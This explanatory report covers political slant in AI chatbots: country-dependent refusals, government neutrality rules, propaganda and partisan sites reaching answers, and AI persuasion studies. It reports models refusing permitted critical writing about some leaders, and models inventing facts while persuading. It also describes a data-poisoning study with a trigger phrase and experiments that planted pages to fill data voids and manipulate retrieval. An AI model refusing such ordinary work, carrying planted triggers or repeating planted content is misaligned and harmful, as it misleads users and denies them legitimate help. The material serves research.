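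For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole, and made seven requests about each. They repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses. An AI classifier sorted these into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
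|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Text justifying or depicting violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap for critical material varied a lot between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones. Claude wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times it was asked, and did the same for King Charles III. It refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping of China, Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and the king of Thailand, sometimes on the grounds that it couldn't make such material about any political leader.

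Some refusals may have been meant to protect people. Models refused to write flyers attacking the Thai king more often than limericks about him, and a flyer could put the person who hands it out in prison. But the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where writing a rude limerick about the king is legal. If models apply Thai law to Australians, the Thai government has gained influence over speech in a country it doesn't govern.

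The laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps models treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive. With only ten places in the test, other differences between them could also account for part of the gap.

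The models don't seem to admire authoritarian rulers either. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments. But they were also less likely to see good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous. A model may therefore criticise the Saudi government when asked for a political judgement, but refuse to write a flyer for an activist. The board says it can't tell whether the refusals come from training text, fine-tuning or deliberate restrictions.

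Models also judge countries' actions unevenly. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models from the United States, Europe and China 5,600 pairs of requests about invented war crimes and other violations of international law. The second request in each pair swapped the aggressor and the victim. A separate AI model scored how differently each model treated the two countries, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

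All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries or pairs like France and Germany. The increase in unevenness ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. So models from countries that don't censor them can also treat countries unevenly, and this can happen without anyone ordering it.

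### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

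The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these principles into purchasing rules with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum took effect on 11 December 2025 and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too.

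Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a document summarising the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of political bias tests and details of any training done outside the United States. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include American states as well as China. OMB tells agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

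Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff dated 8 May, sets out such terms. If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has failed to comply, it can give the vendor notice and a deadline to correct the problem at the vendor's expense. If the vendor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or terminate the contract.

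### Can the two principles conflict?

Government neutrality rules can conflict with accuracy, depending on how an agency defines neutrality. Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election. The accurate answer is yes. OMB's wording allows that answer, because giving a correct answer isn't manipulation. But the Department of Energy's clause prohibits default responses that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Taken literally, this forbids the accurate answer, which disadvantages the view that Biden lost. A sensible official wouldn't read the clause that way, but the vendor can't be sure how an official will read it.

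On other topics, even sensible officials would disagree. Brookings notes that the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of ideological bias. Researchers have repeatedly sent American employers matched fictitious job applications, and on average employers have called back applicants with distinctively Black names somewhat less often. A truthful answer about discrimination in hiring has to include that evidence. One official might see the evidence as the dogma that the order forbids, while another might see leaving it out as a failure of truth-seeking.

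OMB doesn't rank the principles. It comes closest in a footnote saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. That is an easy case because malware is rarely a political issue. In hard cases, the agency that buys the model decides first. A vendor can challenge the decision, but many would probably find it cheaper to change the model.

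### A reasonable buyer or a new curator?

There is a good case for the rule. Governments routinely specify what they buy, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence should get the evidence rather than the developer's politics. The worry also has some basis in fact. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Nazis and of America's founders, possibly because its developers had overcorrected for racial bias. The disclosure terms are useful regardless of the order's title, because outsiders need to see hidden instructions and unpublished bias tests. The order also lets developers sell other versions of their models to other customers.

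As written, the neutrality principle would also rule out a secret instruction to Grok about South Africa, because it is a partisan judgement that users can't see. The federal government buys Grok too, so one test of the rule's fairness is whether agencies respond to a right-wing slant as readily as to a left-wing one.

The main objection is that the rule makes the government a curator with a large budget. The order's wording suggests which side officials should watch. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order as forbidding "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the quoted passage names no dogma of the right. OMB left the mention of DEI out of its memorandum, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, included it in a draft contract clause in March 2026. According to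 the law firm Baker Botts, the draft also let the government test models against benchmarks that it wouldn't disclose.

An agency's choice of questions can bias the results, just as a fact-checker's choice of claims can, and that bias could end up in the model. Suppose a model slips to the left on 5% of the questions likely to cause left-wing slips, and to the right on 5% of those likely to cause right-wing ones. An agency that watches mainly for left-wing dogma tests it with 180 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second, and finds about nine slips to the left and one to the right. If the vendor trains the model to avoid slips like those, it will fix far more on the left than on the right, and a balanced model will end up tilted to the right. If the questions are secret, nobody outside the agency can see why.

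Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticised a revised draft, according to an August report (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA then cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" from the version that became mandatory on 19 October. Jessica Tillipman, a professor of procurement law who had found the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, which is easier to judge than freedom from dogma.

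The government still "reserves the right" to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people.

On 20 October the Pentagon, by contrast, sent its purchasing staff template contract language for enforcing both principles and stressed that compliance was mandatory. So far, no agency seems to have publicly cancelled a contract because a vendor broke the principles. Even so, vendors may adjust their models to avoid a dispute.

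### From government contracts to everyone's chatbot

Purchasing rules don't directly govern the chatbots the public uses, but a second federal measure would. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some slant as deception. Under the proposal, a company might break the law by steering a model towards ideological goals that it doesn't disclose and consumers wouldn't expect (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The draft gives the example of a developer that secretly distorts factual answers to correct "historical injustices" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2026). A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what customers expect.

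In the proposal, the FTC also argues that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The act banned "algorithmic discrimination", or AI output that might lead to decisions that disfavour people. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the Colorado rules as already repealed, so the argument now matters mainly as a warning to other states.

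Developers could find it hard to meet conflicting government requirements. Baker Botts warned that the GSA's March draft might treat tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content. Yet state laws increasingly require these tests, and the Department of Energy requires its contractors to run them.

The constitutional objection is stronger here than for government purchasing, because the FTC would be regulating what private companies tell the public. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth". In a formal comment, EFF (2026) calls the policy a "viewpoint-based prior restraint", meaning that it would restrict speech in advance because of the opinion expressed. EFF adds that letting companies avoid the restriction by publishing disclaimers doesn't solve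 the problem, because it compels them to speak. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative and contrasts it with the "real problem" that the Oversight Board had documented the same month. The federal rules barely address that problem. An agency can ask a vendor what it changed to comply with foreign regulations, but the vendor would have nothing to report if its model had learned from training text to avoid criticising Xi Jinping.

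## How do propaganda and partisan websites get into AI answers?

A government or campaign with no influence over an AI company can still affect its chatbot's answers by publishing web pages. The company may include those pages in the text the chatbot learns from, or the chatbot may find them through retrieval, the live search it runs while answering.

Retrieval picks up new pages much faster than training does. Someone set up a group of American political websites on 15 September 2026, and ChatGPT was citing them by 22 October. A page reaches a model through training only after a crawler copies it and a developer selects it and trains a new model, which usually takes months. Retrieval is also easier to influence, because a page competes with the other pages a search returns rather than with trillions of words. But a developer can block a site from retrieval at once, while it is hard to remove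 what a model has already learned.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined training data as a route for propaganda into AI answers. It searched the web archive Common Crawl for the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But a single release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only one page in 50,000.

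A model doesn't necessarily learn text that Common Crawl has archived. DFRLab gave an older Meta model the opening of an article that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The article came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model completed it almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages.

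DFRLab couldn't run the same test on Pravda, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training text. DFRLab still predicts that the network will "almost certainly" skew future answers, and cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The models in that study learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is probably much easier than changing what a model says about a war that many other pages describe. The experiments with Chinese state media described earlier show that propaganda in training text can shift a model's answers, but so far there is no comparable evidence for Pravda.

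### Data voids

A *data void* is a search query for which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes on the subject fills the results. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people searched for the town's name before officials had released much information, and found false claims that left-wing groups were responsible. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing a term and encouraging people to look it up. Search engine users can see when the results are all obscure blogs, but a chatbot may summarize the same blogs in a confident paragraph that makes this less obvious.

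Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily someone could exploit this. They created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted page's content or link appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42.3% when the page was on an established website or on a new one that the team had manually added to search indexes. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

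These rates apply to people who have already heard an obscure term and ask about it. They would be much lower for a question about taxes or immigration, where thousands of pages compete. Guerra and colleagues also identified features that make a page more likely to be retrieved and cited, including statistics, citations and an early summary. Honest writers use these features too, so a developer can't simply penalise pages that have them.

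### The dispute over the Pravda network

The American Sunlight Project warned in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the Pravda network might exist mainly to influence AI models. The network only copies and translates material from Russian media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Its sites had no search function and scrolled unreliably, which suggested that human readers were not the main audience. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming*, which means publishing material in bulk in the hope that language models will absorb it.

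The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. It extrapolated from two days of output at ten of the 97 sites, and one site produced over half of the articles in that sample. The true figure may be higher because the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

A week later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published an audit for NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They also wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but that figure is an estimate of how many articles the network publishes. Nobody has shown that chatbots use more than a tiny part of them.

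Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support the false claim.

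The citations depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

A researcher can therefore get a higher or lower rate just by changing the mix of questions. NewsGuard based its audit on 15 false stories that the network had spread, where the network's influence was most likely to show. Alyukov and colleagues asked some questions of that kind and some whose answers had been widely reported.

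The wording of a question also affects which sources appear in the answer. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to biased ones, and 24% of responses to requests that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion, such as sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Only two links in the investigation led to the Pravda network.

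The questions don't explain the whole gap between the two Pravda studies. Even if all 21 responses that supported a false claim had come from NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, compared with the 33% NewsGuard found. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots and may have scored them more harshly. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, and that it counted some answers as repeating a false claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation.

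The Harvard researchers conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain most of what they saw. But the two explanations are compatible, because a void explains why a page reaches an answer, while grooming can be the reason someone published it. Guerra and colleagues showed that deliberately filling a void works. The Harvard study suggests, however, that publishing millions of articles achieves little on subjects that reputable outlets have covered.

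Its results also include cases of false balance, which a count of repeated falsehoods would miss. Of the 30 responses that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

### Newer tests of foreign propaganda

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Half of the questions assumed the false claim was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

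They also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context. In one of the failed answers, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention any doubts until the sixth paragraph.

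The British think tank Demos got worse results with more obscure claims, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of responses. In 16.6%, they endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products.

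OpenAI replied that this model has been retired and was never part of the public ChatGPT. The Demos results may therefore apply more to small models that other companies build into their products than to the leading chatbots. Few reputable outlets are likely to have rebutted such bizarre claims, so a data void is a plausible cause.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

American political groups have long published campaign material in the style of local news. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre, describes Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 local-looking websites. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites in a Democratic network, with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times. These sites mixed local sports items with heavily slanted political stories.

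These sites now reach voters through chatbots. On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico*, *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalike sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself.

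The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). Since NewsGuard built the prompts around these sites, the rates for ordinary election questions are probably lower. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside chatbots, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so this gap doesn't show that the chatbots favored left-leaning sources. If those networks had three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning sites, a politically neutral search would produce about the same gap.

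Readers will find it hard to tell from the sites' names who is behind them. The progressive group American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, which reported on who was behind both, has no connection to the similarly named Alaska Independent.

A month after the audit, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported for NPR on the anonymous sites set up on 15 September. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a close House of Representatives race. NPR asked 37 questions, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited it, but declined to answer seven times. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the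 investigation.

One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Beacon. That claim may well be true, but an answer that relied on a site covering only one candidate could still be slanted by the bias of an unknown curator outside OpenAI.

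Local elections are natural data voids. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited another site in the network every time. NPR at first asked each question only once, and chatbots' answers vary. But after telling OpenAI about the sites, NPR repeated the affordability question five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon in every answer.

### What is happening to the sources?

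The operators of this network made its sites easy for AI systems to read. Each site explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers and had a file that listed its articles in plain text. Many reputable publishers block such crawlers.

Suppose reputable sites have 90 pages on a subject and misinformation sites have 10. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found blocking rates of about 60% for reputable sites and 9% for misinformation sites. If those rates applied to a particular crawler, and it complied with the blocks, 36 reputable pages and about 9 misinformation pages would remain. The share of misinformation would double, from 10% to 20%. The real effect is probably smaller, because many sites block only some crawlers. Researchers have measured the blocking but not its effect on political answers, which is still a prediction.

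AI also makes propaganda easier to write. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in an influence campaign and found instructions to an AI left in articles on 50 of them. One article contained the heading "Talk About Putin Positively", followed by a list of the flattering phrases the AI had added. By March 2026 NewsGuard had counted more than 3,000 AI-generated news sites, according to a summary by Sadeghi, who now works at the security company Alethea.

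These counts don't measure how much of this text passes developers' filters and enters the next round of training. If a lot does, new models could inherit the slant of older ones, as they did in the laboratory experiments with number lists and paraphrases. Hundreds of AI-written copies of one claim could also look like independent confirmation.

AI summaries may also reduce the amount of original reporting. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. Some of the difference may arise because Google shows summaries for particular kinds of search. Fewer clicks could plausibly reduce publishers' income, leading them to cover fewer local subjects and leave more data voids. But local news was declining long before chatbots,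 and Metric Media already claimed to be filling a "growing void" in it.

### Should developers filter their sources?

Developers can reduce their exposure to manipulation by excluding certain sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian propaganda from a multilingual model's training text using public blacklists, the developers' own blacklists and EU sanctions. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block Russian state-linked sources or label them clearly. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation by the partisan network and taken "swift action". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements".

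OpenAI's approach relies on readers to judge sites, which they can hardly do when a site hides its owner. But filtering gives more power to whoever draws up the list. A sanctions list reflects the foreign policy of the governments that wrote it, and a company's own list may reflect its staff's politics. Even professional raters can disagree sharply about a particular site, as the disputes over site ratings showed.

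A filter that applies the same rule to both sides can still remove more sources from one of them. If the chatbots had excluded all 12 sites in NewsGuard's audit, about 61 answers would have lost a left-leaning source and about 20 would have lost a right-leaning one, which Democrats might call bias.

Filters also make mistakes, which matter most where sources are scarce. Suppose there are 100 partisan lookalikes and 5,000 genuine small news sites, and a filter catches 90% of the lookalikes but wrongly removes 2% of the genuine sites. It will block 90 lookalikes and 100 real outlets, some of which may be the only reliable source on their town's elections. Blacklists also miss newly created sites, and other websites can repost propaganda from blocked ones. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

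Rules about a site's conduct are easier to defend than rules about its opinions, because people in both parties can check whether a site conceals its owner or has published 16 stories about one candidate and none about the opponent. A chatbot could also keep a site as a source and label it, for example by stating that a Republican-aligned group runs The Alaska Navigator. NPR couldn't find out who runs the Kalamazoo Beacon, but ChatGPT could still have told readers that the owner was unknown and that every story was about McCann.

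Developers and publishers can also add good sources instead of removing bad ones. The political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers, according to NPR. This still depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to check, but it doesn't silence anyone. Where no good source exists, a chatbot can report what is in official records and warn that the rest is campaign material. This is more useful to a voter than a refusal or an unlabelled link to the Beacon.

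## How far do AI answers change people's political beliefs?

When researchers instruct an AI model to change someone's mind about politics, one conversation typically moves that person's opinion by two to ten points on a 100-point scale. The effect in ordinary use seems to be much smaller, partly because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. Most of the evidence also comes from models told to persuade, and their answers are more forceful than normal ones, which lean only mildly.

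### How many people ask

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 Americans in late September, over a month before the midterm elections. 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Some of those who planned to use AI probably never did.

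Each person seems to ask chatbots about elections only occasionally. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures for the last week of September, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every five months. This is compatible with the survey, because a fifth of adults can each ask about the ballot once or twice without making up much of a chatbot's traffic. A larger share of conversations, 5.75%, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which would be one every 12 days for the same person.

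### Facts persuade, including false ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, then compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

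The researchers also had the models try different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying as many facts as possible. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring arguments to the person's views and background, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

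People can also argue from facts, but not as quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

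| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in opinion, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up.

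A developer may make a chatbot more persuasive without trying to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often. OpenAI presumably trained the newer version to give answers people liked, and people may like confident answers full of facts.

### Arguing for candidates

Most people's opinions about presidential candidates are already firm, so they should be harder to change. Two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional campaign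 ads. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations before the 2025 elections moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

A change of 3.9 points on such a scale is a change in how strongly people prefer a candidate, not the percentage who changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers Trump. The Canadian and Polish results are more striking because voting intentions also moved by about 10 percentage points.

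The researchers had told the models to stick to facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one. An AI model checked the claims. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the gap, so left-leaning bias in the AI fact-checker is unlikely to explain all of it.

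Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, notes that right-wing social media users also share more inaccurate information than left-wing users do. A model that learned the case for Trump from their posts would repeat the errors. Vargiu and Nai suggest more generally that persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model trained on fewer good conservative arguments may invent details to fill the gaps.

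The particular candidates could also matter, since the study covered only three right-leaning ones. A model arguing for Trump may imitate the way he argues, including his false claims. Or the evidence for some of these candidates' policies may have been weaker, so the models had to overstate it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models to argue for well-supported positions that are more popular on the right, such as opposition to rent control, without naming a politician. If the right-wing arguments still contained more errors, the likely cause would be the model or its training text. If the gap disappeared or reversed, the cause would more likely be the candidates or the evidence for their policies. Whatever the cause, a conservative who asks a chatbot to make the case for a candidate may well get less reliable material than a liberal who does the same.

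### When people don't know about the bias

People in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues hid the bias. They gave each of 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without saying which.

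In one task, people used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of them began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services, and could change their budget after discussing it with the model.

The biased models influenced people in both tasks, even when the bias went against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

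On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model also moved people in both parties to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further. Perhaps people had learned facts that gave them good reasons to support these policies, or perhaps the "neutral" descriptions were slanted. The experiment doesn't show which, and the same problem arises whenever an ordinary chatbot answer changes someone's mind.

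These effects are probably larger than those of a normal chatbot's political lean, because the instructions were strongly partisan, the topics were unfamiliar, the budget was imaginary, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people, although those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. But the researchers couldn't randomly choose who noticed, and those who noticed may have differed in other ways. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists to correct misconceptions about economics. Suspicion may therefore protect people from slant, but it can also make them reject accurate corrections.

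### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can make beliefs more accurate. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot argued against their reasons. The Science Media Centre reports that belief fell by 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had a sample of the chatbot's claims checked, and 99% were true.

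This was surprising because many psychologists thought such beliefs met emotional or social needs and would resist evidence. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same three researchers repeated the experiment with 2,193 people and changed one feature at a time to see what made it work. People rated their belief from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
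|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| A single message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
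| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the other versions, but informing people worked about as well as trying to persuade them. A chatbot that is only answering a question can therefore change what someone believes.

Other experiments found similar effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect didn't depend on people knowing they were talking to an AI. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* tested 1,224 believers in such theories. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced inaccurate beliefs about stolen elections. However, members of the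 original team ran several of these studies, so more independent replications would be useful.

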